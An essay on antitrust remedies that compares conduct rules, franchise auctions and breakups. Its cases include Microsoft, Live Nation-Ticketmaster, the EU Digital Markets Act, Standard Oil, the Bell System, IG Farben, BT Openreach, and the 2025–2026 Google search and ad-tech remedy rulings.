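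Regulation can also succeed against a strong lobby. American banks are among the best-organized interests in Washington, but Congress passed the Credit CARD Act in 2009, which restricted late fees and charges for going over a credit limit. Sumit Agarwal and three colleagues used data on 160 million accounts to compare consumer cards with small-business cards, which the law didn't cover. They estimated in 2015 that the law was saving consumers $11.9 billion a year, and found no sign that banks had made up the money by raising interest rates or lending less. The rules were simple and the fees appeared on every statement, so officials could easily check whether banks were complying. But several large banks compete for card customers, so the study is weaker evidence about how to control a monopolist.

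### Auctioning the right to serve

Harold Demsetz questioned in *Why Regulate Utilities?* (1968) whether a natural monopoly needs a commission. Many firms can compete for the right to serve a market even if only one can serve it. A town could award the contract to whoever offers customers the lowest price, without knowing anything about the bidders' costs. If several bidders knew how to run the cement works with a fixed cost of $500, they would bid the price down to about $26.83, where the owner just breaks even.

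Williamson objected in 1976 that the winner becomes hard to replace once it has built the network. In his example, cable television in Oakland, California, the winning company made by far the lowest bid in 1970, then fell behind schedule and asked for easier terms. The city agreed to a less ambitious system because starting again would have meant more delay and a lawsuit. Somebody also has to check that the winner delivers what it promised, which is much of the work a commission would do. Oakland may have been unusually bad, though. In 1989 Mark Zupan studied a larger set of cable contracts and found that companies gained little when they renewed them. Auctions work best when the contract is short and easy to describe and a new company can take over the equipment.

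### Microsoft's missing documentation

A court that orders a firm to change its conduct needs much of the same information as a commission. The economists Kwoka and Valletti argue in *Scrambled Eggs and Paralyzed Policy* that firms usually defeat such orders because they understand their own business better than any official. A firm can reach the same result another way or exploit a vague phrase in the order. Kwoka and Valletti favor breakups but accept that the core services of the largest technology companies probably need regulation, because a divided network would tend to grow back together.

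One example is the settlement that left Microsoft whole. It required the company to license the protocols Windows desktop computers used to communicate with servers, so that competitors could make servers that worked as well with Windows as Microsoft's own did. Microsoft had to write the technical documentation within the first three years of a five-year order.

The documentation work went slowly, and a technical committee drew up a plan and a timetable. As the deadline approached, Microsoft asked for two more years. Competitors and the Justice Department complained that the company was stalling, and Microsoft said it was having trouble finding qualified people. A year later the department agreed to another two-year extension. After that also ran out, the department accepted the documentation as "substantially complete" with hundreds of technical problems unresolved. Supervision ended in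 May 2011, nine and a half years after Microsoft agreed to the settlement.

Writing such documentation is hard, which may explain some of the delay. But Microsoft was one of the richest software companies in the world and had little to gain from finishing early. The European Commission had ordered similar disclosures in 2004 and fined the company €280.5 million in 2006 for incomplete work, which gave Microsoft a stronger reason to hurry. The American order also banned certain behavior, such as retaliating against computer makers that promoted competing software. A ban like this is easier to enforce than an order to help competitors. When the order expired, the Justice Department credited it with helping new products such as cloud services to develop, though they might have developed anyway.

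### Live Nation and Ticketmaster

Live Nation, the largest American concert promoter, merged with Ticketmaster, the largest ticket seller, in 2010. After the merger, a venue that chose a different ticket seller might fear losing Live Nation's concerts. The Justice Department allowed the merger on several conditions, including that the company not make its concerts depend on whether a venue used Ticketmaster.

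The company did so anyway, according to Kwoka and Valletti. It argued that the condition only stopped it from withholding all of its concerts from a venue, so it could still withhold one or a few. This reading lasted nine years and made the condition nearly worthless. In 2020 the department had the order rewritten to extend it to the end of 2025, add an independent monitor and set a penalty of $1 million for each future violation. Kwoka and Valletti note that the company paid no penalty for its earlier interpretation. In CPI Antitrust Chronicle, Kwoka cited the new order as a sign that the agencies had learned little about the weaknesses of conduct remedies.

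The Justice Department seems to have reached a similar conclusion. In 2024 it joined 39 state attorneys general and Washington, D.C., in suing Live Nation, and sought to separate the two businesses. The trial began in March 2026. Scannell (2026) reported in *Jury finds Live Nation and Ticketmaster operated as a monopoly* that the department surprised even the judge by settling about a week into the trial.

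Live Nation would keep Ticketmaster. Houghton (2026), in *Live Nation Legal Tracker*, lists the main terms:

- The existing ban on retaliating against venues would last another eight years.
- Ticketmaster's service fees at Live Nation's own amphitheaters could not exceed 15 percent.
- Outside promoters could sell up to half of their tickets through competing services.
- New exclusive ticketing contracts could last no more than four years.
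- Live Nation would pay $280 million into a fund for the states' claims.

The company would also give up 13 venues or, according to Scannell, its exclusive booking agreements with 13 amphitheaters. The rest of the settlement is almost entirely conduct remedies, including an extension of an earlier remedy that the company had already got around.

A few states joined the settlement, but 33 states and Washington, D.C., continued with the trial. On April 15 the jury decided every claim in their favor. It found that Ticketmaster had illegally monopolized ticketing for major concert venues, and that Live Nation had monopolized large amphitheaters and forced artists who wanted to play in them to use its promotion services. Jurors put the average overcharge at $1.72 a ticket. Live Nation estimated damages of less than $150 million before the tripling that the law requires, according to NPR's *A jury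 declared Live Nation a monopoly* (2026).

The states plan to ask for a breakup at a second trial, which could start in February 2027. Live Nation has asked the judge to overturn the verdict, and in November its lawyers were still arguing over how the court should define the market, as Atkins (2026) reported in *Live Nation Cites 2nd Circ. Eyewear Ruling In Fighting Verdict*. The company also plans to appeal, so Houghton expects no breakup before 2028. Law360's *DOJ Defends Live Nation Deal As Boosting Competition Sooner* reports that the Justice Department cited this delay to defend its settlement, telling the judge that the deal would free artists and venues much faster than anything the states could win. The delay is a reasonable argument for some quick relief but a weaker one for giving up the breakup, especially when Live Nation had already spent nine years avoiding a similar order.

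### Who lobbied the Justice Department?

The settlement came weeks after the department's leaders pushed out Gail Slater, the head of its antitrust division, known for pursuing cases aggressively. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) describes how lobbyists in President Trump's political movement pressured Slater to drop the case and appealed to officials above the antitrust team. Slater's acting successor, Omeed Assefi, said he was "very proud" of the settlement. He responded that lobbying was nothing new and that he would meet anyone if his staff were present.

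In October 2026, Live Nation disclosed contacts with the White House that it had not previously reported, including a February call between Trump and the company's chief executive, Michael Rapino. Koenig (2026), in *Live Nation Details Woodward, Trump Role In DOJ Deal*, reports that the office of the associate attorney general, a senior official above the antitrust division, was also involved. Rapino testified that his pay depended partly on "solving the DOJ problem", according to Protos' *Live Nation doubles CEO pay target despite monopoly ruling*, but he said the board cared about how he managed the case, not whether the company won.

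By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this is a serious but incomplete case for capture. The department said in 2024 that the public interest required a separation, then moved toward the company's position, which the company had lobbied for. But it has not been proven that the lobbying caused the change. Officials can also settle because they fear losing, and in March nobody knew how the jury would decide. Law360's *AGs Have 'Significant Concerns' With DOJ's Live Nation Deal* reports that a bipartisan group of state attorneys general has asked the judge for details of the negotiations. A federal law, the Tunney Act, requires the judge to decide whether such a settlement is in the public interest, and he had not ruled by late November.

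Wilson and Brandeis trusted antitrust law partly because they expected a commission to be easier to capture than a court. But the office that brings cases to court can also be captured. The Live Nation case survived because American law lets the states sue on their own, which is close to what Madison meant by a double security. The company would have had to persuade more than 30 attorneys general from both parties to drop the case, which is much harder than persuading one department.

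### The Digital Markets Act

The European Union's Digital Markets Act sets rules in advance to avoid long cases. It applies to "gatekeepers", platforms so large that other businesses depend on them to reach customers. A gatekeeper may not rank its own services above those of competitors, for example, and must let app developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. The European Commission named the first gatekeepers in September 2023, and they had six months to comply. By April 2026 there were seven: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft.

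The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) concluded that the Digital Markets Act was working and didn't need changing. The Commission was judging its own enforcement, but several of the gains it lists are easy to check. Smaller messaging services can now exchange messages with WhatsApp. Competing browsers have reported a surge in use since phones began showing owners a choice of browsers, and more than 40 companies have built services on data that users can now transfer. The Commission also admitted that some gatekeepers had complied in ways that could delay or limit the law's effect. *Two years of DMA* (Heinz and Batista Cabanas, 2026) reports that the European Parliament wanted faster and stronger enforcement.

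The European Commission issued its first fines under the Digital Markets Act in April 2025. It fined Apple €500 million for restricting what developers could tell customers, and Meta €200 million for making users either pay or accept personalized advertising. In July 2026 it fined Google €890 million, partly for favoring its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports results in searches. The Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) dates the start of that investigation to March 2024, so the case took 28 months even though the rules were already written. The fine was roughly equal to one day's revenue for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

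Google had faced nearly the same complaint before. In 2017 the Commission fined it €2.42 billion for favoring its own shopping service. The Commission also ordered Google to treat competitors equally, but let it choose how. Google created a separate shopping unit that bid against those competitors for space on the results page. Kwoka and Valletti report that the unit won most of the auctions, and that outsiders couldn't trace the money well enough to tell whether its bids made commercial sense. Nine years after the first fine, the Commission was still ordering Google to treat other shopping services fairly. This time Google had begun testing changes before the decision, and the Commission called some of them substantial progress.

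BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, is less satisfied. In *Cosmetic compliance* (2026), it argues that six of the seven gatekeepers are probably still breaking the law, often through screens designed to put people off alternatives. ABC Color's *BEUC denuncia que los gigantes tecnológicos cumplen la DMA de forma “cosmética”* (2026) gives some of its examples. Closing a TikTok account takes nine screens and eleven steps. Links in some Windows apps still open in Microsoft's own browser, even if the user has chosen another. BEUC campaigns for stricter enforcement, and the Commission has not ruled on most of its accusations. But they resemble the Live Nation case, where the company interpreted the rule in a way that let it keep what it wanted.

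The Commission can at least extend the law to new services without waiting for a court to find wrongdoing. Two people quoted in CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper rules* say it is close to naming Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud-computing businesses as gatekeepers. Microsoft has complained that regulators are ignoring the growth of Google's cloud business.

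The Commission faces pressure from the United States as well as from companies. *Google hit with $1 billion EU fine* (Foo) reports that the Commission fined Google despite American criticism and threats of retaliatory tariffs. Tariffs could cost European exporters far more than any fine would raise, so even a regulator that no company has captured may have reason to treat a company leniently.

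## What happened when large firms were broken up?

In theory, a breakup needs less supervision than a conduct remedy, because the new companies have their own reasons to compete. The best-known early tests began in May 1911, when the Supreme Court ruled against two of America's largest trusts, Standard Oil and American Tobacco.

### Standard Oil and American Tobacco

Standard Oil had dominated American oil refining since the 1870s, partly because it controlled pipelines and made deals with railways that shut out competitors. The Supreme Court dissolved its holding company, and the subsidiaries became 34 separate companies. Most had served different regions, and nobody redrew their boundaries to make them compete. Some kept pipelines and sales networks, while others, such as Standard of Kansas, had neither.

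Standard Oil's shareholders received shares in every successor company, so the same people owned them all. Project DISCO's *Antitrust in 60 Seconds*, published by a technology-industry group, describes how the FTC later investigated a steep rise in gasoline prices. The agency found that the successors barely competed in one another's territories, and it suggested a law against common ownership.

The breakup didn't necessarily cause the price rise, because Americans were buying cars and the First World War increased exports. Crandall (2001), in *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases*, tested whether the breakup affected crude oil prices and output, using data from 1889 to 1917 and allowing for economic growth, car ownership and new oilfields. He found no effect on prices and weak evidence that output had fallen. Standard's successors lost market share to other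 firms, but Standard had already been losing share before the breakup. Its share of refining capacity fell from 82 to 64 percent in the first dozen years of the century, as competitors emerged around new oilfields in Texas and Oklahoma.

Crandall had only six years of post-breakup data, and the war began in the third year, so he could easily have missed a moderate effect. Kwoka and Valletti point out that the successors eventually entered one another's markets, but a longer delay makes it harder to attribute that competition to the breakup.

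American Tobacco made about 85 percent of the country's cigarettes. The court divided its brands and factories among three companies, which received 37, 28 and 15 percent of national cigarette output. Splitting that combined 80 percent among three owners cut its contribution to the concentration index from 6,400 points (80²) to 2,378. But the companies competed mainly through advertising, and the real price of ordinary brands rose at first. From 1912 to 1949 the leading cigarette makers earned an average of 17.5 percent a year on their tangible net worth, which Crandall notes is about what the trust had earned. Here too, the trust's large shareholders kept important stakes in all three companies.

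The breakup also freed R.J. Reynolds, a chewing tobacco company that the trust had controlled. Reynolds launched Camel cigarettes in 1913 and soon led the industry. Smokers didn't get lower prices, but they did get a popular new product from a company that might otherwise have stayed out of cigarettes.

### Taking apart the Bell System

Until 1984, AT&T ran the Bell System, which provided most of the telephone service in the United States. It had a million employees, and its revenue in 1974 equaled 1.7 percent of the American economy. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, describe its main parts:

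| Part of the Bell System | Business | US market share before the breakup | Owner after the breakup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell Operating Companies | Local calls | Over 85% | Seven regional companies |
| AT&T Long Lines | Long-distance calls | 85% | AT&T |
| Western Electric | Telephone equipment | 82% | AT&T |
| Bell Laboratories | Research | Not applicable | AT&T, except for a part that went to the regional companies |

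Anyone who wanted to sell long-distance calls or telephones needed a connection to the local network, and competitors complained that AT&T's Bell System refused to provide one. The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974. William Baxter, who took over the case in 1981, believed that regulation gave a company like AT&T a reason to shut competitors out. State commissions limited what it could earn from local calls, so it had more to gain from protecting its other businesses. Baxter resisted pressure from the Defense Department and the rest of the Reagan administration to settle on easier terms, and AT&T agreed to a breakup in January 1982.

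The settlement separated the local companies, which were still monopolies, from businesses in which competition seemed possible. The local companies had to give every long-distance carrier equal access to their networks. They could not make equipment or carry calls outside their own areas, and they needed the court's permission to offer information services. After local service was divided among seven regions, most households still had only one local company to choose from.

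Carrying out the plan meant dividing 24,000 buildings, 177,000 vehicles and 70 million customer accounts. AT&T finished on time, two years after the settlement.

Supervising the settlement took much longer. Judge Harold Greene had to decide who would publish the Yellow Pages and whether writing software counted as making equipment. The regional companies asked for 35 to 40 exemptions a year, and by 1993 the average pending request was about four years old. Crandall describes the court as a third telephone regulator, alongside the states and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Congress replaced the settlement with new rules in 1996.

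Separating the local telephone companies from AT&T changed where they bought equipment. They bought 92 percent of it from Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm, in 1982, but only 58 percent by 1986. The number of American firms making telephone equipment rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987. AT&T still had over 90 percent of long-distance revenue in 1984, but its share fell by 22.6 percentage points over the next five years.

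Much of the Bell System later merged again. One regional company, SBC, absorbed three others, and in 2005 it bought AT&T itself and took its name. Another became the core of Verizon. Kwoka and Valletti largely blame regulators, who decided not to make the local companies share their networks. But AT&T had already spent $110 billion on cable-television companies to get back into local service, which suggests that selling local and long-distance calls together had advantages. The reunited companies also faced competition from cable and mobile networks that the old Bell System never had.

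### Did innovation suffer?

Bell Laboratories had invented the transistor and the solar cell, and many people feared that the breakup would ruin it. Watzinger and Schnitzer therefore compared patenting in telephone-related fields of technology, defined as those in which Bell had received at least five patents between 1965 and 1974, with patenting in similar fields where Bell had been less active. Patenting in the two groups rose and fell together until 1982. After that, it grew faster in the telephone fields, by an average of 19 percent, or 1,065 patents a year. The margin of error is wide, from 7 to 31 percent.

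Other companies accounted for the increase and also tried a wider range of technical approaches. Nearly two-thirds of the increase came from firms that already held patents. Watzinger and Schnitzer compared Bell's successors with a weighted mix of IBM, Kodak and General Electric, whose earlier patenting had resembled Bell's. The successors filed about 24 percent fewer patents than expected from this comparison. This may exaggerate the loss, because the government dropped its case against IBM on the day it announced the AT&T settlement, which could have encouraged IBM to do more research. But in a similar comparison, Bell's successors produced about 16 more highly cited patents a year than expected.

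Other telephone companies increased their research spending from about 4 to 6 percent of sales after the breakup was announced. This suggests that the increase in patents reflected at least some new invention, although companies sometimes file more patents without inventing more, and a new federal patent court opened in 1982. Patents still increased by 16 percent when software and data patents, two areas where the rules had recently changed, are excluded.

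One of Bell's inventions shows why a monopoly may waste good research. An engineer at Bell Laboratories built an answering machine in 1934, but AT&T kept it secret because managers feared people would make fewer calls if someone might record them. As in Arrow's theory, the company had existing revenue to protect.

An earlier conduct remedy had done less for telephones. In 1956 AT&T settled another antitrust case by agreeing to license all its existing patents for free. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) found that this led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. Free patents were of limited use to a telephone maker that couldn't connect its telephones to the network.

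Watzinger and Schnitzer also found that patenting in oil-related fields rose by 15 percent after the breakup of Standard Oil. This result is less convincing. They counted a field as oil-related if at least one of its patents from the 1930s had "oil" in the title or the owner's name. A field that had grown quickly for some other reason, such as the spread of cars, was more likely to have such a patent.

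### Would equal access have been enough?

Crandall accepts that the AT&T settlement increased competition but argues that the breakup was unnecessary. He credits the equal-access rule, which he says the FCC could have imposed ten years earlier. He compares the United States with Canada and Britain. Canada opened long-distance service to competition in 1992 and required equal access, but let Bell Canada keep its local network. By 1998 new companies had won as large a share there as they had in the United States in 1990, and prices had fallen faster. Britain required neither equal access nor a breakup, and BT, the former state monopoly, still had about 73 percent of the market after 14 years of competition.

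This is good evidence that equal access matters more than separate ownership once a regulator can enforce it. Canada had an easier task, though. It could copy rules that the United States had already tested, and AT&T and Sprint were ready to enter its market. The FCC had tried to make an undivided AT&T connect its competitors and had failed. Crandall treats that as the regulator's mistake, but AT&T had strong reasons to resist, and the breakup removed them. (Crandall was also a consultant to Microsoft, which was fighting its own breakup when he wrote.)

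### Workers and foreign competitors

Hafiz (2022), in *Rethinking Breakups*, argues that both sides of this debate have neglected workers. A breakup can raise wages by creating more employers that compete for staff, but it can also weaken unions that have learned to bargain with one large company. In telecommunications, union membership fell from 56 percent of workers before the Bell breakup to 24 percent by 2001.

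The breakup probably doesn't explain the whole decline. Union membership among all American workers also fell by about a third over roughly the same period, from about 20 to 13 percent, but telecommunications unions lost more than half their share of the workforce. Hafiz wants agencies and courts to study the likely effects on workers before they choose a remedy.

Some of the gains also went abroad. In 1978 America sold $1.1 billion more telecommunications equipment abroad than it bought, but by 1988 it was buying $2.6 billion more than it sold. This hurt the workers who had made American telephones, but not the customers who preferred Swedish or Japanese ones.

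### IG Farben

The Allies broke up the German chemical company IG Farben after the Second World War because of its importance to the German war economy. The case is useful to economists because governments usually break up firms over problems in their markets, and those problems can distort a comparison of the years before and after a breakup.

IG Farben had been the world's largest chemical company. Duke University's *Competition and Innovation* (2022) reports that the company held 5.8 percent of all patents by German inventors, and up to 16.5 percent in chemistry. According to Time's *The Heirs of I. G. Farben*, the Allies took its 30,000 patents, while the Soviet Union and Poland took the three-fifths of the company that lay in the east. American officials wanted to split the rest into many small firms, but the British and French preferred larger ones. German negotiators dragged out the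 talks until the Cold War made a strong West German chemical industry attractive to the West. The Allies then accepted the German plan almost intact, according to Time. The main successors in 1952 were Bayer, BASF and Hoechst, which had been separate companies until they merged into IG Farben in 1925.

In *Competition and Innovation*, Poege (2022) studied the results using more than 1.2 million German patents and the chemical industry's product catalogs. Bayer and Hoechst soon sold some of the same products, including the active ingredient in aspirin. Patenting rose strongly in technologies where the breakup had reduced concentration. As in the Bell case, domestic firms with no connection to the old company drove the increase. The successors filed more patents too, and each became more specialized. Poege compared the wording of the patents and concluded that firms had not simply become more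 willing to patent minor ideas.

But the Allies also imprisoned 13 of the company's 23 top executives as war criminals. The company lost its patents too, which may have helped competitors as much as the breakup did. Comparing areas of technology within Germany controls for the general postwar recovery, but it can't fully separate the effects of the breakup from those of the punishments that came with it.

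### BT and Openreach

Britain tried to get some of the benefits of breaking up BT without changing who owned it. BT sold broadband to households and also controlled the lines that competitors such as Sky and TalkTalk needed to reach those households. The regulator, Ofcom, first made BT keep separate accounts for its businesses. This did little, and most of the companies that had shown interest in offering broadband in the late 1990s left the market.

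In 2005 Ofcom considered a full breakup of BT. BT avoided it by making 236 legally binding promises. The most important was to put its local lines into a new division, Openreach, which BT would still own but which would have its own board and brand and operate independently. Competitors then installed their own equipment in BT's telephone exchanges, and Kwoka and Valletti conclude that the arrangement worked and benefited consumers.

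They rely on a 2015 study of local areas across Britain, which Valletti wrote with Mattia Nardotto and Frank Verboven. It found that competitors' investment improved the quality of broadband and, in the early years only, increased the number of people who had it. Ofcom was also requiring BT to rent out its lines, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from separating Openreach. Competitors continued to complain that Openreach favored BT, and in 2017 BT agreed to make it a legally separate company that BT would still own.

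American electricity regulators also began with milder measures. In 1992 they told power companies to carry competitors' electricity on the same terms as their own. When the companies found ways around this, regulators required them to publish their prices, and many states finally made them sell their power stations. Partial separation can save the cost of a breakup, but the company still has reasons to favor itself, so someone has to keep checking that it treats competitors equally.

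### Are breakups practical?

Kwoka and Valletti know of no case in which a government tried to break up a dominant firm and either found it impossible or permanently damaged the business. They are replying to critics, who often compare breaking up a merged company to unscrambling eggs. Kwoka and Valletti recommend looking for "fault lines" along which to split a firm, such as the boundaries of companies it has bought.

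The American agencies have undone some mergers years after they took place. Magnesium Elektron, a maker of printing plates, bought its only competitor in 2007. More than five years later, the FTC made it transfer the acquired technology, designs and customer lists to a new owner, and both businesses survived.

In 2009, British regulators ordered BAA, which owned seven of the country's airports, to sell three of them, including two in London. The competition authority later reported more passengers, lower operating costs and better service, although it was judging its own policy.

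Refusing to separate firms can also be expensive. After a hospital group near Chicago bought a neighboring hospital in 2000, it raised prices to insurers by about 24 percent. The FTC found in 2007 that the merger was illegal, but decided that too much time had passed to undo it. Instead, it told the group to set up two teams to negotiate separately with insurers. Few outside observers expected two teams with the same employer to compete.

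Companies often break themselves up, too. During the 1990s, 86 of the largest American firms made 2,307 acquisitions and 1,611 divestitures. The consulting firm Bain studied about 40 large divestitures and found that they typically took 12 to 18 months and cost about 1 percent of revenue.

Kwoka and Valletti would separate the businesses that technology companies have bought or built around their core platforms. They do not argue for splitting the platforms themselves, such as Facebook's social network, because they expect that one firm would come to dominate again.

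### Crandall's and Hovenkamp's doubts

A breakup can be possible without helping customers. *The AT&T Divestiture* (Crandall, 2007) found no evidence of higher output or lower prices from 18 of 19 major monopolization cases. In 1948, for example, the Supreme Court ruled against Hollywood's biggest film companies, which then had to give up their cinemas. Ticket prices seem to have risen afterward, although television was changing the business at the same time.

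Hovenkamp told Knowledge at Wharton that America has "a very poor track record with respect to breakups". He says injunctions, the narrower court orders he prefers, have worked much better.

Crandall's research doesn't support that preference. Some of the 18 disappointing cases ended in conduct remedies. In *Injunctive Relief in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases* (Crandall, 2002), he and the economist Kenneth Elzinga examined ten cases that ended in such orders and found that some orders achieved nothing and others probably left consumers worse off. These findings are evidence against most monopolization cases, whatever the remedy. Delay may be partly to blame. The government often wins only after new technology has begun to solve the problem, so a quicker breakup might have done more.

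### Which firms get broken up?

The successful cases are also a poor guide to breaking up a typical large firm. A company that sells a division voluntarily has chosen one it can do without, and it wants the sale to go well. The coalfield's railway might willingly sell a hotel beside its station, but it would resist selling its mines, especially if owning both the railway and the mines let it squeeze independent mines. It could also mix the two businesses' staff and accounts to make them harder to separate. Bain's figure of 1 percent of revenue is therefore probably too low for a forced breakup.

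Courts have also been selective about which firms they break up. Crandall found 423 monopolization cases that the government won or settled between 1890 and 1996, and only 63 led to a divestiture or dissolution. In 43 of those, firms had coordinated their prices, so a court could often dissolve the organization they used to do it. Another 17 involved mergers. Only three involved a single firm that had neither gained its power through mergers nor conspired with others.

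Judges have tended to avoid the harder breakups. In 1953 a court found that United Shoe Machinery had an illegal monopoly, but refused to divide it into three because it made all its machines in one factory. Such refusals could help explain why Kwoka and Valletti found no breakups that failed because the firm was impossible to divide.

Hovenkamp exempts recent mergers from his criticism, since he thinks courts can usefully undo them. Kwoka and Valletti would also start with acquisitions. The three disagree most about firms that grew mainly without buying other companies, and there are very few historical examples to settle the question.

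## Why have courts recently left dominant technology firms whole?

Since September 2025, American judges have rejected the government's attempts to make Google sell its Chrome browser and its advertising exchange, and to make Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp. Both Google decisions relied on a test that an appeals court set out in 2001, when it reversed an order to break up Microsoft.

### The Microsoft test

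In 2000 Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ruled that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, tried to monopolize web browsers, and tied its own browser to Windows. He ordered the company to split into an operating-systems business and an applications business. He held no evidentiary hearing on the remedy and explained it in four paragraphs. One of his reasons was that the government had won the case and so had "some entitlement to a remedy of their choice".

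In *U.S. v. Microsoft Corp* (2001), the federal appeals court in Washington threw out Judge Jackson's order to break up Microsoft. The judges upheld only the finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, and they couldn't tell whether Jackson would have ordered a breakup for that alone. They did not rule out a breakup, but they told the next judge to look for a "significant causal connection" between Microsoft's illegal conduct and its monopoly.

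Proving that a violation preserved a monopoly is harder than proving the violation itself. Microsoft had obstructed the Netscape browser and the Java programming language, both of which might have let the same programs run on any operating system. Nobody could know whether they would have succeeded. To establish liability, the government only had to show that the conduct was reasonably capable of helping Microsoft keep its monopoly. The appeals court reasoned that a stricter test would let monopolists escape the law by crushing new rivals early. For a breakup, the judges wanted clearer evidence that the conduct had helped Microsoft keep its monopoly. Even Judge Jackson, who had ordered the breakup, had found too little evidence that Netscape and Java would have created real competition if Microsoft had left them alone.

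Suppose the coalfield's railway company, which also owns mines, withholds wagons from the independent mines. The independents could prove a violation by showing that the shortage was likely to help the company take over the coal trade. To make the company sell its mines, they would also have to show that it owed its dominance largely to the shortage, and the company could reply that it was dominant because it owned the best seams.

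The test protects whatever part of a monopoly a firm earned honestly. It also favors firms that attack their rivals before those rivals have shown what they can do. After the reversal, the government gave up on splitting Microsoft and settled the case.

### Google keeps Chrome

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements that appear beside search results. Google had paid Apple, phone makers and other browser companies more than $26 billion in 2021 alone, largely to be their default search engine. The government asked Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser and, if other remedies failed, the Android operating system.

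Mehta refused both requests in his *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The illegal restraints were in Google's contracts with other companies, and he found that Google had not used Chrome to impose them. According to National Law Review, he also thought separating a free product Google had built itself would be messy, slow and risky for consumers.

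Mehta banned exclusive contracts instead. He also ordered Google to give qualified competitors some of the data behind its search engine and to supply them with search results for a limited time. A search engine improves by learning which results people click on, so Google's contracts had helped it collect data that its competitors couldn't get. But he let Google keep paying for default placement, partly because a ban would have hurt the companies that depended on the money.

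Generative AI also influenced Mehta's decision. Chatbots had begun to answer questions that people once typed into Google, and he thought AI companies were better placed to challenge Google than any traditional search company had been in decades, except perhaps Microsoft. He treated this as a reason for caution. He also extended the ban on exclusive contracts to Google's own AI app, so that Google couldn't repeat its tactics in the new market. Montoya (2026) argues in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* that the opposite of what Mehta expected has happened since.

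Carrying out the order has been slow. A second *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued in December, settled the details in 95 pages. Almost a year later, Mehta complained in court that the preparations were still dragging on, Koenig (2026) reports in *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*. In November 2026, the technical committee that oversees the order was still advising him on whether AI companies could receive Google's search results. According to Koenig (2026), in *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*, the committee said they could, but that Google could stop them from using the results for "grounding", which means basing a chatbot's answers on them.

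Both sides have appealed. Google wants the appeals court to overturn the finding that it broke the law. The government wants the court to uphold that finding but reverse Mehta's decision to let the payments continue (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states that joined the case argue that continued payments would let Google "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Dreid, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, 2026). The D.C. Circuit will hear the case in January 2027.

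### How Google tied its advertising tools together

When someone opens a news site, computers auction the advertising space before the page finishes loading. The publisher uses a program called an ad server to choose which advertisement to show. Advertisers bid through buying tools, and an exchange matches them with publishers. Google owns a major product at each stage: the ad server DFP, the exchange AdX, and the buying tool AdWords (now Google Ads).

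In April 2025 Leonie Brinkema, a federal judge in Virginia, ruled that Google had illegally monopolized the markets for ad servers and exchanges and had tied its ad server, DFP, to its exchange, AdX. Publishers needed both products to reach all the advertisers who used AdWords.

Google had also used several rules to favor its ad exchange, AdX. "First Look" let AdX buy ad space before other exchanges could bid. "Last Look" let it see the best outside bid and beat it, so if another exchange offered $2.00, AdX could win with $2.01. Publishers tried to get around this with header bidding, in which code on the web page collects offers from several exchanges before Google's ad server chooses an ad. Kirkwood (2026) explains in *Can the EU Still Break Up Google?* how Google weakened header bidding with its Unified Pricing Rules, which stopped publishers from setting a higher minimum price for AdX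 than for competing exchanges.

The Justice Department wanted Google to sell AdX and publish the code that runs DFP's final auction, and to sell the rest of DFP if the other remedies didn't work. In a brief filed before the remedies trial, the Justice Department (2025) argued that structural changes would "reach the root of the evil", meaning Google's common control of the three products. Congress had reasoned similarly when it told the railways to give up their coal.

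### Why Brinkema refused a sale

The government had a stronger case for a breakup here than it had for forcing a sale of Chrome. Google built Chrome itself, but it got its ad server and the beginnings of its exchange by buying DoubleClick in 2008. Brinkema had also found that Google acquired its monopolies illegally, whereas Mehta had found only that it illegally maintained monopolies. Brinkema acknowledged that this made the question of a breakup "arguably closer".

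She rejected all three structural remedies anyway in September 2026. She adopted the D.C. Circuit's causation test, although that circuit's precedent doesn't bind her court. According to National Law Review, she found lawful reasons for Google's success, including years of investment, acquisitions that regulators had cleared, and the advertisers AdWords attracted through Google Search. She had never found the DoubleClick purchase anticompetitive in itself. She also noted that no court had ordered a divestiture for tying integrated technology products.

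Brinkema doubted that a sale would work. AdX depends on Google systems with more than 100 million lines of code, and moving comparable products had taken five to eight years. The government had not identified a viable buyer. Montoya objects that interested companies did testify, but could hardly commit to buying AdX before examining it. Some obvious buyers would also have raised problems. Digiday's *Why Google’s ad business escaped a breakup* reports that Brinkema said during the trial that a sale to Microsoft would need its own antitrust review.

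The government had never argued that DFP's auction code was part of the violation, which weakened the case for publishing it. Outsiders would also have struggled to run the code, because one of DFP's functions depends on a daily calculation that takes 4,000 machines ten hours. Selling the rest of DFP might have raised costs for publishers, more than 90 percent of whom use it for free.

Some of these obstacles grew while the government waited. Google bought DoubleClick in 2008 and combined the ad server and exchange into one product in 2018, five years before the Justice Department sued. Kwoka and Valletti advise dividing firms along the boundaries of companies they have bought, which is much harder 18 years after the purchase. If courts treat integration as a reason not to order a sale, a firm that expects a lawsuit has a motive to integrate its purchases quickly.

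### What Google must do instead

Brinkema accepted most of the conduct remedies that the two sides had proposed:

- Google may not make publishers who use one of the two tied products use the other, and it must drop First Look, Last Look and the Unified Pricing Rules for the sales that the order covers.
- AdX must send live bids to competing ad servers on the same terms as it sends them to DFP.
- Both AdX and DFP must work with Prebid, the leading open-source software for header bidding.
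- AdWords may not favor Google's own products when it bids for display advertising on the open web.
- Publishers may take their DFP data to a competing ad server and see AdX's bids, including the losing ones.
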